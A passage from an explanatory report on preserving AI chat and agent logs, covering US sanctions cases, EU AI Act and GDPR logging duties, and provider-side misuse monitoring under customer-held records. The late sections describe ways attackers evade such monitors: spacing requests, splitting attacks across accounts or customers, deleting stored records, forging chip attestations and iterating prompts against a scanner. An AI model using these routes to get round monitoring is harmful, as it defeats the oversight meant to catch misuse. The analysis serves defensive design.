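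This comparison rests on weak evidence. Neither the SEC nor the courts can measure compliance with anything like trucking's roadside inspections. A fall in SEC cases after January 2025 could mean that bankers had stopped using WhatsApp for business or that the agency had stopped looking. Stricter archiving may also push the most sensitive conversations onto personal phones or into phone calls, where investigators can measure even less. The evidence that the dispute-based duty works is largely one company's change of policy, while WWE's executives disregarded two written notices. But they did so before the Google rulings, so their conduct can't show whether those rulings deter anyone.

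### Deleted prompts

Courts have started to apply the duty to preserve evidence to AI chats. In the easiest case, H. Gregory Harp, a solo lawyer in Alabama, filed a brief with four invented quotations and denied that AI had written them. On 20 April 2026 the judge ordered him to hand over his ChatGPT history. Three days later Harp deleted the account and received a $5.27 refund for the rest of the month. He could otherwise have used the account until the day after the court's deadline. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama drew an adverse inference that ChatGPT had produced the quotations. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) lists penalties including a public reprimand and a six-month suspension from practice.

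Harp destroyed a specific record after a judge had asked for it, so his case is a poor guide to a company whose prompts expire on their own. A dispute over the game *Subnautica 2* is more relevant. The South Korean publisher Krafton had bought the studio that makes the game and owed its former owners an extra payment if sales were good. In May 2025, Krafton forecast that the payment would be at least $191.8 million. On 2 June, its head of corporate development warned the chief executive, Changhan Kim, that dismissing the studio's leaders probably wouldn't cancel the payment and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT for help.

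Kim pasted some of ChatGPT's answers into Krafton's Slack, and the company followed most of the advice, including a plan to take control of the game's publication. In its March 2026 opinion in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, the Delaware court quoted those answers at length and ruled against the company. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, according to a footnote in the opinion.

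Krafton argued that the deleted chats dated from before it could reasonably have anticipated litigation, according to Levine and Medina (2026), in *The CEOs Chatbot History At Trial*. That is debatable, because Kim's colleague had mentioned a lawsuit before Kim consulted ChatGPT about the payment. The date Kim deleted the chats matters more, because the duty to preserve records covers any that exist when it begins, including older ones. No published ruling settled the question, though the court could return to it when it decides on damages. The studio's side may have deleted chats too. One of the founders suggested, on the day Krafton dismissed him, that his colleagues check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything "incriminating".

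No court appears to have sanctioned a company just for letting its employees' AI prompts expire by default. The publishers' motion against OpenAI concerns a provider's logs of its customers' chats, and much of it is about deletions during a lawsuit. The closest guide is an older case about text messages, *Goldstein v. Denner* (2024), in the Delaware Court of Chancery. A hedge fund trader had set his iPhone to delete texts after 30 days and didn't change the setting after a litigation hold. Laster, who also decided that case, treats a failure to turn off automatic deletion as unreasonable. A company that kept deleting prompts after 30 days despite a hold would probably fail the same test, though a federal judge would still need proof of the company's intent before drawing an adverse inference.

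Law firms now base their advice on this assumption. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* tells businesses to expect demands for prompts, outputs and system logs. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* cites commentary that the duty may extend to AI that a company uses through a cloud service. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) recommends that anyone hiring an expert witness preserve the expert's prompts from the start. Levine and Medina want litigation holds to cover temporary chats, system prompts and personal AI accounts. But they also suggest temporary chats as one way for executives to reduce legal risk when no hold applies.

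### Agent logs that expire before anyone complains

An agent's log is harder to preserve than a phone's messages because several companies hold parts of it. Suppose the home insurer receives a letter from the homeowner's lawyer about the refused claim. The insurer has to stop deletion in its own audit log and tell the vendor to keep the agent's searches and drafts, because a court may decide that the insurer controls those records if it has a contractual right to them. The insurer should also ask for the provider's 30-day copy if it still exists. One surviving copy may be enough to avoid sanctions, because Rule 37(e) doesn't apply when lost evidence can be replaced.

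The insurer would take a serious risk if it turned logging off after the letter arrived. An opponent could use the cloud platform's log of administrative changes to find out when it did so and compare that date with the letter's, much as Laster compared the Signal settings with the events of the WWE sale.

If the agent never stored its prompts, the insurer has none that it must preserve when a dispute begins. A court could then order the insurer to start saving them. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to save user data that its servers held only briefly in working memory. The court didn't punish the company for failing to save the data earlier. Such an order could help show whether the agent still makes the same mistake, but it wouldn't recover the missing record of the homeowner's claim.

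How much evidence survives therefore depends heavily on the retention period the insurer chose beforehand. Suppose complaints arrive an average of 60 days after a refusal, and the chance of a complaint on any given day stays constant for those who will eventually complain. If the insurer deletes each log after *r* days unless someone has complained, the share of disputed refusals whose logs survive is

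1 − e^(−*r*/60).

| Logs deleted after | Disputed refusals with a surviving log |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 180 days | 95% |

Real complaints won't follow the formula exactly, but if the duty to preserve evidence starts with each complaint, an insurer that deletes its logs after 30 days would lose most of the evidence without breaching that duty. The homeowner's lawyer could try to extend Laster's reasoning about mergers and argue that an insurer refusing thousands of claims a year should always expect some lawsuits. Judges would probably hesitate to accept this, because almost every large business can expect some lawsuits, and the argument would turn a duty to preserve evidence for a particular dispute into a general duty to keep records.

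## Which laws require AI logs, and do they bind the deployer?

Some laws already impose general record-keeping duties on particular industries or uses of AI. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It will require both sellers and deployers of certain "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. But these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover only logs under a company's control. The US has no equivalent, though older rules on hiring, lending, insurance and medical records already bind many deployers.

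### The AI Act's three logging duties

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including screening job applicants, judging whether someone can repay a loan, and pricing life and health insurance. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk. Home insurance claims aren't on the list, so even if the home insurer were in Europe, the Act would not require it to log how its agent refused the burst-pipe claim, although a wrong refusal could hurt a family as much as a rejected job application.

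In the Act, "provider" means the company that sells the high-risk system under its own name. For a hiring tool, that is usually the application vendor, not the company that supplies the model.

The vendor must design the system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The log must be able to capture events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and events that the vendor and the deployer need for their own monitoring. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must also be able to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the match.

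There is no such list for hiring tools. A vendor might log only that the tool scored an applicant at 10:14 and leave out the score, the instructions and the CV. That would probably fall short, because nobody could detect discrimination from times alone, but the vendor can't look up which fields would be enough.

The other two duties are to store logs. Article 19 (shown with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires vendors to keep the logs their systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* says the period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs with the records that law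 already requires.

No article expressly requires the deployer to keep logging switched on. But the deployer must follow the vendor's instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer that turned logging off against those instructions would breach this duty. If the vendor shipped the tool with logging off and never mentioned it, a regulator would have a better case against the vendor than against the deployer.

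### Logs "under their control"

Both storage duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act doesn't define control. It could mean holding the files, or it could include a contractual right to obtain them, which is how an American court might treat records held by a vendor. The distinction matters most when the vendor hosts the log.

| Where the log is | Must the vendor keep it? | Must the deployer keep it? |
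|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own cloud account | Probably not | Yes |
| Vendor's servers, with an export button for the customer | Yes | Arguable |
| Vendor's servers, without customer access | Yes | Probably not |
| Model provider's servers only | Arguable, if the vendor can retrieve it | Probably not |
| Nowhere | Nothing to keep | Nothing to keep |

A zero data retention (ZDR) contract rarely prevents compliance, because the vendor can still log every prompt and answer itself. The vendor may lose details that exist only in the model provider's systems, such as the results of a search the model ran there, unless the provider returns them with the answer.

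But if the vendor also advertises zero retention, and its tool discards everything once the recruiter has seen the score, neither the vendor nor the employer holds a log. The employer could argue that it hasn't breached Article 26(6), because the duty covers only existing logs under its control. That argument looks strong on the wording, but the employer would still have to show how it monitored the system without logs.

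The vendor has a weaker defence because Article 12 doesn't limit its duty to logs under the vendor's control. A hiring tool that can't record the events needed for monitoring therefore breaches the article, whoever would have held the log. It is less clear whether a tool complies if it can log but the vendor's standard contract keeps logging off. The vendor would argue that the tool technically allows logging. A regulator could reply that the function doesn't enable monitoring if no customer may use it. The regulator's reading fits the article's purpose better, but no court can test it against a hiring vendor until the duty applies.

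In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It requires a vendor and its model provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply, and adds fines for breaching this duty. A vendor with zero data retention (ZDR) could use the agreement to specify what the model provider must send back with each answer. The duty doesn't expressly require the model provider to store anything.

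An employer that adapts a general-purpose AI system into a tool for screening CVs may also become the "provider" of a high-risk system and take on the vendor's duties under Articles 12 and 19. A personnel department that routinely pastes CVs into a general chatbot might become a provider without realising. The chatbot's maker doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

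The European Commission may eventually clarify the control clause, because the Omnibus now requires it to issue guidelines on deployers' duties. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on the duties of providers and deployers is still to come, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Such guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say.

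### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The duties for hiring and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

An exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that one lawful sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore supply the same tool to new employers in 2029, and neither the vendor nor those employers would have to keep logs under the Act.

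The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, because vendors often replace the model. Replacing it could well count as a significant design change, but the Omnibus doesn't address this specifically. Vendors that want to stay exempt therefore have a reason to keep an older model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

Vendors also lack a finished standard for what to log. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for logging (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for publication on 14 June 2027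 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025), which would leave vendors less than six months before the first deadline.

A vendor that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, mentions only one such standard for high-risk AI so far, on quality management. Vendors can already design their logs around the ISO draft, but this doesn't give them the presumption of compliance.

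### Storage limits under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, restricts the logging of personal data. Its data-minimisation principle allows a company to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose, and its storage-limitation principle forbids keeping data that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. A full log of a hiring tool contains applicants' names, work histories and sometimes illnesses, so the employer has to justify what it records and how long it keeps those records.

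A legal duty to keep AI logs gives a company much of the justification it needs under the GDPR to keep the personal data in them. The regulation allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, and the company can refuse to erase data it needs for that purpose. A vendor that processes CVs for an employer must normally return or delete them when the contract ends, but not if EU law requires it to store them. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Once the duty applies, an employer asked for a three-month-old log can't credibly say that the GDPR made it delete everything.

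Until the duty to keep logs applies in December 2027, or if its tool is exempt, the employer needs another legal basis for its logs, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the applicants' interests. A European home insurer would always need another basis, because the duty doesn't cover it. It could probably justify a secured log that helps it answer complaints, but it would have to make that case itself, and a lawyer worried about the GDPR might advise against keeping one.

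Even a covered employer can't be sure how much text it may keep. Article 12 lists no fields for hiring tools, so a data protection authority could ask why the log needs the whole CV. The employer could instead record the score, the selection criteria, the model version and a reference to the CV in its applicant database. This duplicates less personal data, but if the employer deletes the CV before the log, an auditor will be unable to check the score.

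The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as a disability or trade union membership mentioned in a CV. A legal obligation alone isn't enough to justify using such data, so the employer also needs one of a short list of exceptions, for example for duties under employment law. The AI Act already let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but it doesn't cover keeping sensitive data in logs generally.

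The six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law "provides otherwise". The GDPR allows storage only for as long as necessary, without specifying a number of months, and the AI Act's minimum is part of what makes storage necessary. Read literally, each law refers to the other. The more sensible reading is that only a specific rule with a different period can replace the six months, since otherwise any employer could cite the general principle and delete logs early. Beyond six months, the employer has to judge which period is "appropriate".

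### American rules that reach deployers

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU minimum. This includes the data that went into the system and the results, such as an applicant's score. The regulations can also cover a vendor that screens applicants as the employer's agent.

Several older rules don't mention AI but cover some of what it produces.

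| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Employers and some vendors | Data used in or produced by automated decisions | 4 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Business communications | At least 3 years |
| Regulation B | Lenders | Applications and information used to evaluate them | 25 months for consumer credit |
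| California claims regulations | Insurers | Claim files detailed enough to reconstruct events | Current year and the previous four |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, health insurers and their vendors | A record of activity in systems that hold patient data | No period specified for the raw logs |

The claims regulations would help the homeowner more than the AI Act would. A California insurer's file must contain the notes and papers that reasonably pertain to the claim, in enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct what happened and when. The outdated policy that the agent retrieved and the draft that the automatic check blocked arguably belong in that file. The insurer could reply that nobody saved the blocked draft, but an examiner might then ask how anyone could reconstruct the refusal without it.

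Brokers have to decide whether a conversation with an AI is a business communication. A chatbot's message to a client about a trade clearly is one, while an analyst's private request to summarise an article may not be. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used, but this is guidance, not a separate rule.

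Lenders must also give a rejected applicant specific reasons, either immediately or on request. This discourages them from buying a tool that returns only a score, because they would have no reasons to give.

The health rule requires "audit controls" that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. A hospital could satisfy it with a log showing that a doctor opened a patient's file at 9:40 and sent part of it to an AI tool. The rule does not expressly require the hospital to store the tool's reply, although duties to document treatment might.

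These rules mostly cover records that a business makes or receives. Unlike Article 12, they don't generally require a vendor to build a system that can log its own steps. California's law on police reports comes closer by requiring agencies to keep the AI's first draft as well as the finished report.

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, don't require developers or deployers to keep logs of ordinary use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Under ZDR, developers may learn about fewer incidents and so report fewer.

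### A German employer screens applicants

In a hypothetical case, a German machinery maker with 1,200 employees and annual sales of €300 million buys a hiring tool in 2028. The vendor launched the tool that January, too late for the exemption, and runs it on an American company's model under zero data retention (ZDR). On 1 March the tool gives an engineer's application 34 points out of 100. A recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 50, and the engineer receives her rejection letter on 1 June.

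The events below are probably the ones that matter, given the purposes in Article 12. The tool writes its log to the employer's cloud account.

| Event | Who records it | Minimum period under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tool receives the CV and returns a score, with the criteria and model version | The tool, in the employer's log | 6 months, for the employer |
| Vendor changes the tool's instructions or model | Vendor, in its technical documentation | 10 years after the tool's launch |
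| Model processes the prompt | Nobody at the model provider, because of ZDR | None |
| Recruiter accepts or overrides the score | The tool, if the recruiter does this inside it | 6 months, for the employer |
| Recruiter decides in a meeting or by email | The employer, if it chooses to | None |

The last two rows could decide a dispute about whether a person really reviewed the application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that inputs, outputs and timestamps aren't enough when people and AI decide together, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. The employer would need to name the reviewer and record what that person could do when the tool behaved abnormally.

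Six months may also be too short for the engineer. German equality law has long given a rejected applicant two months to make a written claim for discrimination compensation, and then three more months to sue. She could send her claim as late as 1 August and sue as late as 1 November, but if the employer deletes each entry six months after the tool writes it, it will delete her score on 1 September.

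In general, if an employer takes *d* months to reject someone after scoring the application, the log has to survive for

*d* + 2 + 3 months

to cover both deadlines. Six months is enough only if the employer rejects people within a month. Here *d* is three, so the employer would need eight months. It could pause deletion when it received the written claim, but if *d* exceeded six months, the entry would be gone before the applicant even knew of her rejection. An employer could reasonably treat the longer period as the "appropriate" one, and the legal deadlines would help it justify the extra storage under the GDPR.

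Several bodies could ask about the log. The market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, can demand it from the employer, along with any logs the vendor controls. The data protection authority can inspect it under the GDPR. A public body that enforces equality law can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the vendor or employer where necessary. The works council can ask for the information it needs to check how the employer uses the tool on staff, including the recruiter.

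The AI Act gives the engineer no right to the whole log. The employer must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in such decisions, and she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in her rejection. Under the GDPR she can also request a copy of her data, which would probably include the 34 points. If the log no longer exists, the employer may be able to explain how the tool generally works but not why it gave her that score.

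### Who checks, and what a missing log costs

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, best known for regulating telecoms and energy networks, has the central role in enforcing the AI Act. The law that gave it this role took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to companies that use AI. For the machinery maker, the regulator most likely to look at its log could therefore be a data protection authority, which would be concerned with whether the log stores too much.

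The maximum fine is also higher for keeping personal data too long than for failing to keep logs. An employer that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the machinery maker, 3% would be €9 million, so its maximum is €15 million. The lower figure applies to smaller companies and, under the Omnibus, to "small mid-caps", companies just above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. Breaching the GDPR's storage principle carries a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of turnover.

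Fines depend on the case and are usually far below these limits. But in 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for keeping old tenant data too long, a decision the company fought in court for years. No one has yet paid a fine under the AI Act for deleting a hiring log too early, because the duty to keep those logs hasn't begun. A cautious employer might therefore delete its logs as soon as six months have passed, even if some applicants could still sue.

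If one company develops both the model and the hiring tool, the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises that company. The office can order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to assess compliance. Such an order could stop future deletions, as Judge Wang's order did at OpenAI, but couldn't restore logs already deleted. A national authority would still supervise an outside employer that deploys the tool.

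Nobody outside the vendor has to test a hiring tool's logging before sale, because among the uses listed in the annex, the Act provides for outside assessment only for biometric systems. Vendors of hiring tools assess themselves, much as makers of truck logging devices do. Even a careful assessment would show only that the tool can log, not that the machinery maker's log for March contains every applicant the tool scored.

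Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't require tamper-evident logs or regular checks for missing entries, and the Act sets no minimum frequency for inspections of employers. An inspector could compare the log with the applications in the employer's recruitment database, but would first need a reason to visit. If the German employer's log left out one applicant in ten, this could go unnoticed until one of those applicants complained. American insurance examiners and brokerage regulators already inspect companies' files routinely, so a sector's older record-keeping rule may lead to more checks than a new AI law.

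## Can safety monitoring work if the customer holds the records?

An employer can keep its hiring tool's log in its own cloud account for six months without anyone opening it. But to catch misuse, a person or program has to read the records while an attack is still under way. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) are both designed so that the customer stores the records and the provider's software checks them.

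### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under EFS, a bank still sends its requests to Claude in readable form, because the model can't answer them otherwise. The data for monitoring then goes into storage that the bank rents from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The bank can control the encryption keys and access rules, and log every access.

Automated systems search a "rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. According to Anthropic, any flag goes directly to the bank, whose own staff decide whether it shows real misuse. Many regulated companies are allowed to show privileged legal papers or unpublished financial information only to people cleared to see them, and they already employ such people. They also wanted to avoid having another company store their data, because they would have had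 to notify their own customers and update contracts.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A company that says it uses EFS may therefore have chosen only one of the three, and Anthropic could still hold its records.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Suppose a bank makes a million model calls a day, each with 76 kilobytes of text, and keeps everything for 30 days. It would hold about 2.3 terabytes, which costs roughly $52 a month to store. At typical list prices, writing 30 million records would add about $150 a month, and sending each record once to software outside the bank's cloud would add about $205. The total is about $400 a month, roughly the cost of one day of a security analyst's time. Reviewing the flags will probably cost far more because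 the customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

Published accounts disagree about how long customers must keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* states that the 30-day requirement stays and only the storage location changes. The Stack reported that customers store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be right if customers may set any policy that covers the monitoring window, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the window's length. Help Net Security notes that the length matters because an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out requests.

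Anthropic is rolling out EFS in phases, and only to eligible customers. According to the sign-up form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the company will check applicants' eligibility and doesn't guarantee access. For customers on Amazon's platforms, the interim offer of zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1 runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

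### Private Safety Processing

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises the implementation guide OpenAI publishes for customers. OpenAI's system stores less, keeping an interaction only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set rules that delete them sooner.

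OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where each record is, but no copy. If the customer turns on its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

Automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives a safety signal with only a category and a severity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and can choose to send OpenAI the text to appeal or to help with an investigation.

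OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September 2026. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Zero data retention customers who use the system have to set up their own storage. In a second version, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Neither version covers consumer ChatGPT accounts.

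### What a sample can miss

Providers want records that span multiple requests because some attacks consist entirely of innocent-looking steps. But a classifier won't refer an innocent-looking request, so under PSP its text is stored only if the sampling policy selects it.

Suppose the policy picks each request at random with probability *s*, and an attack consists of *n* related requests that no classifier flags. Software can't connect two requests unless it has at least two of them, and the chance of that is

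1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* − *ns*(1 − *s*)^(*n* − 1).

| Related requests | At least two stored, 10% sample | At least two stored, 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 92% | 6% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 60% |

The sampling rates here are hypothetical. In OpenAI's example of a cyberattack split between two conversations, a 10% random sample would include both requests in only 1% of cases. If the provider instead picked 10% of accounts each week and stored everything they sent, it would have both requests in 10% of cases. That method would do worse against an attack of 40 requests, because the provider would have no text from 90% of attackers.

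OpenAI may also keep a compact trace, such as a score, of the requests it doesn't store. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). EFS appears to store more of the traffic, which would make it better at finding slow attacks but make a breach more harmful.

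### Software that reads what staff can't

OpenAI promises that its personnel can't see stored content, but its software has to decrypt that content to scan it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* raised this objection to both companies' systems in the summer. At the time, neither company had explained how its scanner would read the data or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper on PSP. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it.

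The provider's software already reads every prompt to answer it, which weakens the objection. Scanning keeps the text readable for weeks instead of seconds. A customer that holds one of the keys can also monitor the scanner. If each decryption requires the customer's key service, that service can log every request, and a bank that saw 40,000 decryptions on a day with no alerts could ask why. The bank could also refuse to decrypt anything, but the provider would then have good reason to suspend the bank's access to the model.

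Secure hardware could give the customer control over which software reads its records, as well as a log. Confidential computing uses processors that encrypt their working memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded. A bank could set its key service to release keys only to a machine running a scanner the bank has approved. The provider could then own the machine without being able to read the bank's records on it.

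This protection is fairly cheap. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) reports that turning on confidential computing on Nvidia H100 chips cut language models' throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by 4% to 8%. The loss shrank as the chip handled more text at once. On ordinary processors with similar protection, throughput fell by less than 10% and delays grew by less than 20%. A scanner that costs $100,000 a month to run might therefore cost $4,000 to $9,000 a month more on protected chips.

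A purely mathematical proof that the scanner ran correctly would remove the need to trust the chip, but it takes much longer to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

Attackers can also break the chips' protection. In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations, which let them make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Most criminals on the internet don't have that, but the company that runs the data centre does, and it may be the company the customer wanted protection from.

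Practical problems remain even if the hardware is sound. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing and attestation offer stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. The misuse scanner has to be updated as attackers change their methods. If it changes weekly, a customer such as a bank would have to approve 52 versions a year or trust someone else to approve them. Apple handles this for Private Cloud Compute by publishing every version. A misuse scanner is harder to publish, because attackers could run it themselves and rewrite their prompts until it stopped flagging them. An auditor bound to secrecy could inspect it instead.

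A customer can also limit what the scanner sends out. If each alert gives only one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, it has 64 possible values, or six bits, about enough to encode one letter of the alphabet. A compromised scanner would have to send hundreds of alerts to leak a long prompt, and the customer would notice.

### Looking at groups instead of individuals

Providers can also learn about misuse from summaries that describe many users at once. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. The system then titles each group and discards those with too few users. Staff see only the remaining groups. The researchers estimate that this costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Anthropic used the system to find a network of accounts producing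 search-engine spam.

Clio relies on a model to remove private details, and models make mistakes. In *Urania* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Google built a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the output.

Group summaries that guarantee one user's conversations will hardly affect the result are unsuitable for catching a lone attacker, such as someone planning a break-in. They suit widespread abuse, such as spam or a jailbreak that thousands of people copy. They also require access to conversations, so a provider could run them on customer-held records only if each customer gave the software access.

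### When the customer is the suspect

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's API key, the bank wants to know, and its staff can immediately check whether the traffic came from their own software. The bank probably also wants to know if an employee uses the model to attack someone, but the alert might go to that employee's friends or manager.

The arrangement fails when the customer is the attacker. Under EFS, the flag goes to the customer, who will ignore it or learn to avoid the next one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention whether Anthropic also receives a signal it could act on. Anthropic's checks on live traffic can still block individual requests, but a patient attacker gets around them. PSP is safer in this case because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can close the account without the customer's help.

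A guilty customer could also delete the stored records or withdraw its key. OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing, but it can't restore the text. The provider could suspend the account over a missing record unless the customer has a good explanation, such as an outage at its cloud company.

Even an innocent customer can lose the records, because an intruder who controls its cloud account may delete them. One attacker in Anthropic's September report gained that control within hours. The large cloud providers offer write-once storage, which prevents even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date. A 30-day lock would keep the intruder from erasing the evidence during that period, but the customer also couldn't remove a record it had stored by mistake.

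Attacks spread across several customers are also harder to detect when each customer holds its own records. A criminal with stolen keys from five companies could send a fifth of the work through each, so each company's storage would hold only a fragment. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the patterns it wants to catch, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the scanner may compare different companies' records. Banks that keep their data in separate accounts for legal reasons might not allow such comparisons.

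Safety therefore depends heavily on which customers the provider accepts. A criminal's front company is less likely than a large bank to pass an eligibility check, so Anthropic's check may do more than the scanner to stop attackers from using EFS. Such a check also favours large, established companies, and a small law firm with an equally good reason for confidentiality may have to leave its records with Anthropic.

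### Checking a false alarm

Under PSP, the provider in the earlier calculation might see only 48 alerts for severe cyberattacks, 47 from security testers and one from an attacker. Suspending everyone would cut off 47 innocent testers, but if the provider asked them first, the attacker would also claim to be a tester.

A customer can appeal by sending OpenAI the text, but some honest customers aren't free to share it. A law firm that defends hackers, for example, may have privileged conversations about how its client broke in, and no right to show them to OpenAI. A provider that treated failure to send the text as evidence of guilt would punish that firm. An attacker could also remove the incriminating lines before sending the text.

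The provider could detect the editing without storing the text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and the function is designed so that nobody can find a different text with the same hash. If OpenAI stored the hash of each interaction, it could hash whatever the customer sent and compare the two hashes. Convective's description of OpenAI's index doesn't mention such a hash.

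Someone who has the hash of a prompt can use it to test a guess about the text. If they suspected that the prompt was "Should we buy Acme?", they could hash those words and see whether the result matched. To prevent this, the customer's software can add a long random number to the text before hashing and store that number only with the customer's copy.

### A chain of three entries

Hashes can protect the deployer's own audit log in the same way. Suppose the home insurer logs three events: its agent retrieved version 12 of the homeowner's policy, automatic check number 5 blocked the draft, and claims handler number 40 approved the second version. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

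*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*).

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function, *H*, which multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record's number, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0. The second hash, for example, is 7 × 12 + 5 = 89.

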